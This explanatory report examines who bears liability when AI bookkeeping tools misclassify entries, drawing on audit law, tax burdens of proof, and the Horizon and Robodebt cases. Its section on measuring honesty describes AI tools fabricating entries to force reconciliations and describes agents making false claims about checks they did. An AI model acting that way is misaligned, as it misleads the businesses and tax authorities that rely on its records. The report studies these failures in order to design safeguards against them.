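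The auditor's duty is less definite when nothing is flagged. An auditor who tested only selected entries should still consider whether the rest could contain a material error, and do more work if there is a reasonable possibility that they do. The test results can't be reliably extended to the remaining entries, because the auditor did not choose the tested ones at random. The board declined to say whether it is enough for software to examine every entry and find nothing. In its example, a program matches every invoice to a shipment using the company's own data, and the auditor may still need to check a sample against customers' orders and payments.

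When the tool didn't flag the loan payments, the auditor has a defense only if the rest of the work was sound, including a test of the loan balance such as a confirmation from the lender. An auditor who saw a flag and closed it without opening the loan agreement is in a worse position, because the file shows there was a reason to look.

### What inspectors and regulators have found

PCAOB inspectors concluded that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Results improved again in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026), and *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports the same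 for the six largest firms. Crediting AI for this improvement would require evidence of which audits used it.

*False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that even the world's largest accounting firms have not controlled AI's tendency to produce false information. Jim Logothetis, the chair of the PCAOB, expects AI to make accounting stronger but to do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

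In the most relevant enforcement case, which did not involve AI, the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers in 2024 for copying papers from earlier audits, changing the dates and recording reviews that never took place. Its work had gone into more than 1,500 SEC filings. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million. A language model can write a convincing record of a review in seconds, so a complete audit file is becoming weaker evidence that anyone did the work.

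### Who can sue the auditor?

The company can sue because it hired the auditor, but a court may reduce or refuse damages on the grounds that the company's own staff or software made the error. Auditors, however, have less freedom than software vendors to limit what they pay. In Britain, shareholders must approve an agreement that limits the auditor's liability, and a court can override an unfair one. The SEC does not regard an auditor as independent if the client agrees to cover the cost of the auditor's own negligence.

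Lenders and investors usually have no contract with the auditor. The classic American case involving such a lender is Ultramares v. Touche (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had approved the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and the auditors had not checked them against documents. Ultramares relied on the balance sheet when it lent to the importer, and it lost its money.

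New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that allowing it could expose accountants who made a careless mistake to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let a fraud claim go to a jury, because an auditor who claims, without any real basis, to know that accounts are right may be liable to people who rely on them. An auditor who closed all 538 flags unread and then signed would risk such a claim.

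The leading English case is Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It alleged that the audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an investor or as an existing shareholder who bought more shares. The audit was meant to help the shareholders as a group supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

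Suppose the small company's tool records a $50,000 loan as sales, the auditor misses it, and a bank lends money because of the false profit. The bank's chances of winning a negligence claim against the auditor depend on where it sues.

| Place | What the bank generally has to show |
|---|---|
| New York | The auditor knew that this bank would rely on the accounts for a particular purpose, and dealt with the bank in a way that showed this |
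| Many other US states | The auditor knew that the client would give the accounts to a lender for this kind of loan, even if not which lender |
| England | The auditor knew that the bank would receive the accounts and probably rely on them for this loan, and it is fair to impose a duty |

British audit reports usually include a statement that the auditor accepts no responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders. Audit firms adopted it after a Scottish court in 2002 allowed a bank's claim against the auditors Bannerman Johnstone Maclay to proceed, partly because the auditors had not disclaimed responsibility. A lender that wants protection should ask the auditor for a written agreement before making the loan.

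Investors in listed American companies have further claims under securities law. Someone who buys or sells shares on the market generally has to show that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly, so an honest failure to notice an AI error is not enough. Buyers in a new share issue don't have to prove this if the auditor approved false accounts in the offering documents, but the auditor can escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably.

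Who loses money depends on the direction of the error. The original loan error understates profit and overstates debt, so a lender who relied on the accounts would have been too cautious, and a buyer may have got the shares cheaply. The shareholders who lost money are those who sold at a price that reflected a profit of $70 million when the company had made $120 million.

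## Who has to prove what went wrong?

Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. This often determines who pays for a wrong ledger, because few small businesses can show why their software chose a particular account a year ago. Dealers Auto Auction, which blamed its software for missing cash reports, lost partly because it could not show that the software had failed. The shareholders who sold too cheaply would have to prove that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly, and most of the evidence is in the auditor's files.

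### Tax disputes and lost records

| Dispute | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| US tax | The taxpayer, that the IRS's figure is wrong |
| US accuracy-related penalty | The IRS, that there are grounds for it (individuals only); then the taxpayer, reasonable cause |
| US fraud penalty | The IRS, that the taxpayer meant to evade tax |
| UK tax | The taxpayer, that HMRC's figure is wrong |
| UK penalty for an inaccurate return | HMRC, that the taxpayer was careless or acted deliberately |
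| Claim against a software vendor | The customer, that the vendor broke its contract and caused the loss |

In most of these disputes, a party only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. But to prove tax fraud, the IRS needs "clear and convincing" evidence, so it would struggle to win a fraud case over a bank charge that an AI tool invented and nobody noticed.

A taxpayer without supporting records can lose a dispute with the IRS even when the ledger is right. Suppose the owner's brother lends the company $30,000, and the AI tool correctly posts the deposit as a loan. The IRS can treat an unexplained deposit as income. If nobody can find a loan agreement or any sign of repayment, the company may owe $6,300 in tax on money it borrowed. Section 7491 of the US tax code can shift the burden of proof to the IRS, but only for taxpayers who produce credible evidence, have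 kept the required records and have cooperated. Companies worth more than $7 million cannot use this rule.

The small company in the loan example would have to prove reasonable cause to avoid the $2,100 penalty. It would need to show what the tool displayed, who looked at it and which documents that person opened. If the software kept only the final account code, the company would have little evidence beyond the owner's memory. American courts may also assume that evidence a party could have produced, but didn't, would have hurt its case.

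A British company starts in a better position because HMRC has to prove carelessness. But HMRC could point to a loan balance that didn't move after a year of repayments, and a tribunal would then expect an explanation. Carelessness also extends the time HMRC has to assess more tax, from the normal four years after the end of the accounting period to six. If the company acted deliberately, the limit is 20 years. If HMRC finds the loan error in the fifth year and cannot prove carelessness, it cannot collect the £12,500 the company should have paid.

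A customer who sues the vendor is in the weakest position. The vendor has the records of which model version ran and its confidence scores. Intuit's customers usually have fewer rights to demand documents in arbitration than in court.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The most serious case of wrong records from accounting software is Horizon, a system the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon was a conventional program with bugs, not AI. ICL, which became part of Fujitsu, supplied the software.

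Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches under contract. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and cash delivery and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmaster counted what was there, and if it was less than Horizon's figure, the system showed a shortfall. Some shortfalls were false. In 2015 a bug recorded one £8,000 transfer of cash four times, which left a Scottish branch apparently £24,000 short.

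Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. Sub-postmasters could pay it at once or agree to settle it later, and they had to accept the figures before they could start the next trading period. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as debts the sub-postmasters owed, and many used savings or borrowed money to pay them.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, refused to pay about £26,000, and the Post Office sued him. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and no access to Fujitsu's records, and he lost. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

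The criminal cases were worse. Biles (2025), in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, reports more than 700 prosecutions for crimes such as theft and false accounting. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters lacked the accounting and computing skills to find the faults. The government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 more, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department was still slow to review those cases.

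English law made these prosecutions easier. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. An earlier rule, since repealed, required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* says the Law Commission, which recommended the repeal, gave considerable weight to a professor's 1991 comment that most computer error is "either immediately detectable" or comes from wrong data. That was not true of Horizon, and it isn't true of the loan error, since the bank feed was accurate and every total agreed.

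A defendant could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence needed to do so. BCS, the British professional body for computing, told the government that defendants had struggled to get system logs and error reports, Computer Weekly reported.

In 2019, 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates won two judgments in the High Court. In the first, Mr Justice Fraser held that the older standard contract made sub-postmasters liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. In the second, he found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but the claimants received only about £12 million after legal and funding costs.

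The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the false shortfalls.

Unlike a sub-postmaster, a business with an AI bookkeeper chose its software and can compare the ledger with statements from its bank and lender. A business that has to use somebody else's system is in a position closer to the sub-postmaster's. Suppose a café chain calculates its franchisees' fees with an AI tool and bills one owner £8,000 that she doesn't think she owes. If her contract treats the chain's figures as correct, she has to disprove them, and only the chain has the records she needs.

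### Will Britain change the presumption?

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but only about its use in criminal trials. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts use computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

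She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, so the presumption stayed in place. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, believed the minister would rather change the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited the minister's comparison with France, Germany and India, which have stricter tests for computer evidence. In the same debate, Lord Beamish, another campaigner, thought the government was treating the issue as "too hard to deal with".

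Changing procedural rules may not be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included a narrower item on hearsay from computers and compliance with existing conditions. In its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The same limit may well apply to the presumption that computers work correctly, which is also common law. Abolishing the presumption would not be enough either. The Court of Appeal blamed the wrongful convictions largely on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems.

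The presumption makes even less sense for a language model. A model can work normally and still record a loan payment as an expense, so proof that it was working is almost no evidence that the entry is correct. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed separating rule-based programs from complex probabilistic systems, scrutinizing the latter more closely and putting the burden of proof on the prosecution. Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the committee's review of a similar American proposal, Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses.

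### When the government's system is wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also did not use AI, accused benefit recipients of owing money. Between 2015 and 2019, the government divided each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. Averaged over the year, that income is A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government asked people to disprove debts calculated this way, often with payslips that were years old.

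The Australian government claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. The law required it to prove each debt, and a person's average income could not do that. The Federal Court declared one of the debts invalid in 2019, with the government's agreement. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

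A tax authority that made the same mistake would have a legal advantage, because taxpayers generally have to disprove its figures. It may also get the money first, as HMRC can recover some tax debts directly from bank accounts. *HMRC bank account raid powers spark concern over burden of proof* (Harris-Davison and Grice, 2026) reports questions about how HMRC calculates those debts.

IRS employees may not use generative AI "to make binding determinations or actions on taxpayer rights", according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). They must also validate anything the AI writes before sending it to a taxpayer. The policy is part of the IRS's internal manual, which courts generally do not let taxpayers enforce.

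The policy does not cover older kinds of automation. A manager must normally approve an IRS penalty in writing, but the tax code exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In Walquist v. Commissioner (2019), the Tax Court applied this exception to an accuracy-related penalty that a computer imposed with no employee involved. Under regulations from 2024, the exception ends if the taxpayer challenges the proposed penalty and an IRS employee considers the reply, so replying is worthwhile.

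Like some private lawyers, the IRS has cited a case that does not exist, in a motion in Khoja v. Commissioner. At a March 2026 hearing, Judge Jennifer Siegel questioned the IRS lawyer who signed the motion about the apparent use of AI and the office's safeguards, Bloomberg Government reported. The false citation doesn't show that the IRS had the tax wrong, but few taxpayers without a lawyer would think to check whether the government's cases are real.

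Taxpayers who have to prove an HMRC decision wrong need to know how HMRC made it. HMRC says AI does not replace human judgment, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice*. Thomas Elsbury, whose business prepares tax claims with software, asked whether the staff who check research tax credits used generative AI. HMRC first refused to release the information it held, then refused to say whether it held any. Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC* reports that a tribunal called this change "beyond uncomfortable" and ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held the information.

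### Could HMRC demand prompts and agent logs?

HMRC is also seeking more information about taxpayers' software. It can already require documents it reasonably needs to check someone's tax. The law defines a document as anything in which information is recorded, so a saved chatbot conversation about a deduction probably qualifies.

HMRC's *s114 and Sch 36 FA 2008 information powers Draft Legislation*, published in July 2026, would extend HMRC's power to inspect computers to cover any "relevant thing", meaning "anything where there is to be found information" that HMRC may require. The government introduced the Finance Bill on November 3, and HMRC expects the change to take effect in 2027.

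Agent logs are almost certainly covered. HMRC's explanatory note, *Clause 1* (2026), lists "audit & transaction logs", metadata and the logic of software. It doesn't mention AI or prompts, but the definition is wide enough to include a prompt that bears on the tax. If the owner asked a chatbot whether the payments to First National were deductible, HMRC could probably ask for the question and the answer, but it would have no good reason to ask for unrelated chats, such as questions about a divorce.

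Software companies currently help HMRC examine their products only voluntarily, according to HMRC's *How to do a compliance check*. The draft would add anyone who "created, developed or produced" the product to the people who must give reasonable assistance, which could include both the vendor and the model developer. A vendor could hand over the settings and the model version, but it may not be able to explain why a language model chose a particular account.

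In response to concerns about the breadth of the change, HMRC says it creates no new freestanding power. Officers would still need an existing legal right to the information, and the current safeguards would remain. For example, HMRC generally needs the taxpayer's agreement or a tribunal's approval before it can demand records about a taxpayer from someone else, such as a chatbot company. HMRC also argues that taxpayers no longer keep all their records on one computer they control, and that the information needed to understand a figure may not exist as a separate document.

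Critics mainly object that the wording is too broad. Recap, which makes tax software for cryptocurrency owners, told HMRC that the measures were wider than the evidence supported and could endanger its customers' physical safety. ICAEW's *The Finance Bill* lists a request for an explicit rule that a human must authorize the notices HMRC can send to financial institutions without tribunal approval. Chatbots raise another privacy problem because one account may hold tax questions alongside medical and family matters. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) notes that the draft does not give HMRC unrestricted access to conversations. Still, somebody has to separate the relevant messages from the rest, and the bill would be clearer if it specified who.

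Logs could help either side. If the log shows that the owner clicked "skip" when prompted to say whether the payments to First National were for a loan, HMRC can use that as proof of carelessness. If it shows that the owner opened the agreement and corrected eleven of the twelve payments, HMRC would find it hard to argue that missing the twelfth was careless.

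## How can AI-prepared records be made checkable?

A log helps the owner or HMRC only if the software recorded the right facts and nobody changed them afterwards. Developers have proposed several designs that make AI-prepared books easier to check. Each design catches only some errors, and a surprising number of them miss the loan error.

### A link from every entry to its document

The simplest design attaches the supporting invoice, receipt or contract to each entry, so a reviewer who clicks on a $90 fuel entry sees the receipt. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting assistant, traces every figure in a report or tax filing back to its source in this way. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) similarly connects each of an AI agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct them from the full record. The paper demonstrates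 this on data analysis and coding, not on accounts.

A link from an entry to a document shows that the document exists, but the document may not support the entry. In the FinBalance test, many entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Links also don't reveal missing entries. Software can catch some of these by numbering every document that arrives and listing those without an entry, but it would still miss a bill that never reached the company.

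In the loan example, the tool would link each payment to a real line on the bank statement, but the entry would still be wrong. A better rule would require a document that shows which account to use. For regular payments to a bank, that document is the loan agreement, and the tool would leave the payments unposted until somebody supplied it.

### Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed

A company may be tempted to alter its records after receiving a letter from the tax authority. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, gives a typical design. Each row of the log contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, which the program calculates from the sequence number,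 the previous hash and the row's other contents.

If someone changes row 212 to say that the owner approved an entry, the row no longer matches its hash. If the person recalculates that hash, row 213 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the system could recalculate every row, and then only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that if the company under examination runs the log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company. A sub-postmaster with an independent copy of each day's last Horizon hash could have proved that someone later altered that day's records.

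An unaltered log may still be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, because the software had hashed a record that was already false. A log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28. For bookkeeping, it is therefore better for the ledger software or the bank to record what an agent did than for the agent's own software to do so.

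For the loan, a perfect log would accurately record that the tool posted $4,166.67 to an expense account each month, based on a line in the bank records and with 97% confidence, even though the entries are wrong. The log would still be valuable later as evidence in a dispute.

### Fixed rules that test what the AI proposes

Fixed rules are more consistent than language models, so some designs let the model propose an action and have an ordinary program decide whether to allow it. In *Janus* (2026), an AI agent proposes a payment and a fixed validator approves or refuses it. Janus holds the payment until the decision is logged. Anyone can later rerun the validator on the stored inputs to confirm that it followed its rules. The design does not guarantee what the model will propose next.

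AccountAgent divides the work in a similar way. The model reads and interprets documents, fixed engines do the calculations, and access settings prevent any one role from both recording and approving a transaction.

A rule against recording payments to a lender as expenses, except for the interest on the lender's statement, would stop the loan error. The rule works only if First National is on the list of lenders and the payee is taken from the bank feed. If the rule relies on the AI's own description of the payment, and the AI has described it as rent, the payment passes the check.

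The main limit is that a rule catches only the errors its programmer thought of, as the Brazilian test showed.

### Reconciliation to outside balances

Comparing the loan balance with the lender's statement can reveal an error that nobody predicted. Software can make the comparison compulsory by blocking the year-end close until somebody explains any difference.

Because of double entry, this check can also catch errors in profit. A company's profit equals the increase in its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), plus anything it paid out to its owners, minus anything they put in. If the assets, the debts, and the amounts that went to and from the owners are all right, total profit must be right too. Correcting the loan from $200,000 to $150,000 raises net assets by $50,000. The owners put nothing in, so profit must rise by the same amount, from $70,000 to the true $120,000.

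Reconciling balances with outside records does not catch a mix-up between two accounts that both affect profit. If the tool records $2,000 of client entertainment as advertising, every balance agrees and profit is correct, but the company pays $420 too little tax because American companies generally cannot deduct entertainment. Some balances have no outside record to compare with, such as the value of old stock or of a customer's debt that may never be paid. Reconciliation also misses a loan that the person checking the accounts doesn't know exists.

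### A language model for the facts and a solver for the tax

Fixed rules can also calculate the tax itself. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests a system in which a language model turns a written description of someone's finances into a program in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules and asking what follows from them. A solver then calculates the tax from that program.

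Their data came from SARA, a set of invented tax cases based on nine sections of the US tax code, which its creators had edited to remove ambiguity. They used the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

- The model reads the law and the facts and calculates the tax itself.
- The model translates both the law and the facts into Prolog, and the solver calculates the tax.
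- The model translates only the facts. It gets people's own Prolog version of the law and five similar cases with their translations.

The system refused to answer if the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds. Some versions made two separate attempts and also refused if the answers differed.

Jurayj and colleagues then assigned a dollar cost to each result. Overstating the tax cost the full overpayment. A substantial understatement cost the accuracy-related penalty, and a smaller one cost nothing. A refusal cost $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. The average cost over all 100 cases is the lowest price a company could charge for the service and break even after paying for its mistakes.

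| System | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3 translates the law and the facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 translates the facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 translates the facts only, two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
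| GPT-4.1 translates the facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 translates the facts only, two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |

In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute the $15.78 to a system that makes two attempts, but their table lists it for GPT-5's single attempt. The table must be right, because the two-attempt system's ten refusals alone cost $27 per case.

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. GPT-4.1 made eight mistakes that cost about $23,400 in total, while GPT-5 made nine that cost $228. A second attempt was well worth it for GPT-4.1 because it removed nearly all of that cost. For GPT-5, it removed three mistakes that had cost nothing and added five refusals that cost $270 each.

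If a vendor tuned a product to minimize the cost under this pricing, the product would learn to lean towards paying too little tax, because overstating the tax by $1,000 adds $1,000 to the cost and understating it by $1,000 adds nothing. The formula also leaves out interest, the cost of correcting a return, and any penalty for negligence, since Jurayj and colleagues assume that using AI is not negligent in itself.

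The cases are also much tidier than real finances. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, who helped create SARA, write in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) that they never intended it as a real-world example of tax preparation. With only 100 cases, the costs are uncertain, and the $15.78 could plausibly be $5 or $26.

Some models may also have seen the cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found signs of this in every model they checked, most strongly in Gemini 3 Pro. They then changed the numbers in the cases and in the law, much as Congress changes thresholds from year to year. On yes-or-no questions that need arithmetic, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96% to 70% when it worked alone, but only from 96% to 93% when it translated the facts for a solver. Even with a solver, o4-mini dropped from 85%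 to 70% on questions about the amount of tax.

On questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, the models did better without the solver. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% alone and 80% with it. That is discouraging for the loan example, where the difficulty is classifying the payments. If the model describes them to the solver as business expenses, the solver will deduct them.

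The translation makes the mistake easier to find because the reviewer sees one line listing a $50,000 expense paid to a bank, instead of a page of fluent reasoning that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Tax law as code

GPT-5 did best in Jurayj and colleagues' study when people had already translated the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for that job. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. For example, personal interest is not deductible in the US, but interest on many mortgages is. Ordinary programming languages make the programmer merge the rule and its exceptions, and a lawyer then struggles to compare the result with the statute. In Catala, the programmer writes them separately, as the law does, and the language works out which one applies. Merigoux and colleagues used it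 for sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits. They also proved that their method of converting Catala into a more basic language preserves its meaning.

The proof doesn't cover whether the programmer understood the law. Writing the rules by hand is also slow and expensive. Han and colleagues note that the IRS's Direct File, a free filing service, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Their system keeps each line of a tax form as a separate small program and rewrites only the lines that disagree with completed returns, which makes errors easy to locate. For the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got one line wrong, the refund calculation, so every return with a refund was wrong.

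The 51 test returns that the best version got entirely right covered about 73% of the branches in the rules, so more than a quarter of the special cases went untested. Han and colleagues also compared 50 lines of Claude Opus 5.5's code with a human-written version and found that seven could give different answers. Six were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the human version wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 threshold instead of $200,000.

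The formal rules have to run in a solver, because a model given them as instructions may not follow them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that running Prolog versions of tax rules in a solver exposed contradictions in the law, but that adding the same rules to GPT-4o's instructions did not significantly improve its reasoning.

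Tax code written this way would accept the $50,000 if the AI entered it as an ordinary expense. It could reject the entry if the form also asked for the opening loan balance, new borrowing, principal repaid and closing balance. The AI would enter an opening balance of $200,000, no new borrowing, no principal repaid and, from the lender's statement, a closing balance of $150,000. Those figures contradict each other, so the program could refuse to file the return.

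### Can honesty be measured?

Some errors will get past all of these designs, so it matters whether the AI reports its uncertainty. Testers can measure this without deciding whether software can intend to deceive. They can count how often a tool reports differences it cannot explain, how often it describes its work accurately, and how often it is right at each level of confidence it reports.

A tester can plant a $400 gap between the ledger and the bank statement and see whether the tool reports it or makes up a bank charge. The FinBalance experiment found that feedback that rewards agreement makes tools more likely to make up entries. A vendor can prevent this by letting the reconciling agent compare balances but not post entries. In the loan example, the honest result is "a $50,000 difference from the lender's statement, cause unknown". An agent that could post entries might record the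 $50,000 as money from the owners, which would make the loan balance match but leave the false deduction in place.

A tester can compare a tool's account of its work with a log kept outside the tool. If the tool reports that it checked the loan balance against the lender's statement, the log should show that it opened the statement. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that a single reliable record can disprove a claim, but confirming a claim such as "I changed nothing else" takes a complete record of what the tool did.

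A person who reads only the tool's summary will miss these problems. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, proposes an AI reviewer that works only from records it cannot change and directs people to those records instead of its own summary. The survey suggests judging the reviewer partly by whether its users reach correct conclusions faster without simply accepting what it wrote.

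Confidence is harder to get right because most tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. On that exam, even a student with a 10% chance of being right should guess. Nine of the ten popular AI tests the paper examines score answers only as right or wrong. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they end up with models that guess.

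Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. Let t be the confidence that the tester wants before the model answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75% a mistake costs 3 points, and with t at 90% it costs 9.

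*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, tested this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. All four declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each would have scored higher by answering nothing. The paper also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, which the questions did not mention, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

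A tool can often decline to answer without being a good judge of its own accuracy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models and found that telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% then made almost no difference. An AI bookkeeper with the same fault would ask its user about too many routine items, such as fuel receipts.

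A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 97 of every 100 entries it rates at 97% are right. Calibration on one kind of data may not carry over to another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate checker to decide which of a model's answers to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, the checker cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5% while releasing more of them. But on a second set of questions, it scored lower than a system that never answers. A vendor that has calibrated its tool on records from shops and restaurants should therefore test it on law firms' records before selling it to them.

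### When should the software ask a person?

A calibrated confidence rating can tell the software when to escalate, meaning refer an item to a person instead of deciding it. Suppose that the tool is right with probability p, a mistake costs L, and a review costs c. Posting the entry without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. A review costs c, if the reviewer always finds the mistake. The tool should therefore escalate when

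(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

The loan error costs the company $3,600 in penalty and corrections. If having someone check the loan agreement costs $50, the tool should flag the entry for that check whenever its confidence is below 98.6%. At 97% confidence, the expected loss is $108, more than twice the cost of checking. A product that posts every entry above 95% confidence would wrongly skip the check in this case.

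The threshold depends on what is at stake, so one setting for the whole ledger makes little sense. With reviews at $50 each:

| Mistake | Cost of the mistake (L) | Escalate if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the office supplies account | $10 | Never |
| A $500 invoice paid twice and not recovered | $500 | 90% |
| The small company's loan error | $3,600 | 98.6% |
| The listed company's loan error, penalty only | $2.1 million | 99.998% |

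Moon traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. It is the same as Kalai and colleagues' threshold with t = 1 − c/L. For the small company's loan, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is 71 points, while most AI tests deduct nothing.

The rule can fail when the software applies it to one entry at a time. Each of the twelve loan payments accounts for only $300 of the $3,600, which lowers the threshold to 83.3%, so at 97% confidence the tool would post all twelve without review. But all twelve entries depend on what the payments to First National are for, which a single $50 review can establish. The software should group entries that would be wrong for the same reason and compare the cost of a review with the cost of getting the whole group wrong.

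The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, a review saves half as much and the threshold for the loan falls to 97.2%. An overconfident tool does more damage. If it reports 99% confidence for payments to lenders but is right only 95% of the time, it will not request a review, and each such decision will save a $50 review but cost an average of $180 in errors.

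## Do the present rules reward accurate and honest AI?

An overconfident tool costs its user money, but only the vendor can correct it, and the vendor has less reason to do so if it doesn't pay for the mistakes. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in cases of accidents, pollution and dangerous products. Much of their theory also applies to bookkeeping. One large difference is that a car crash is obvious, while a company may never notice that its software has wrongly deducted a loan.

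### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) starts from the idea that an efficient legal system minimizes the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In areas such as accidents and pollution, this suggests that the party that can avoid the loss most cheaply should pay for it. If nobody knows which party that is, the party that can most easily bargain with the other to prevent the loss should pay.

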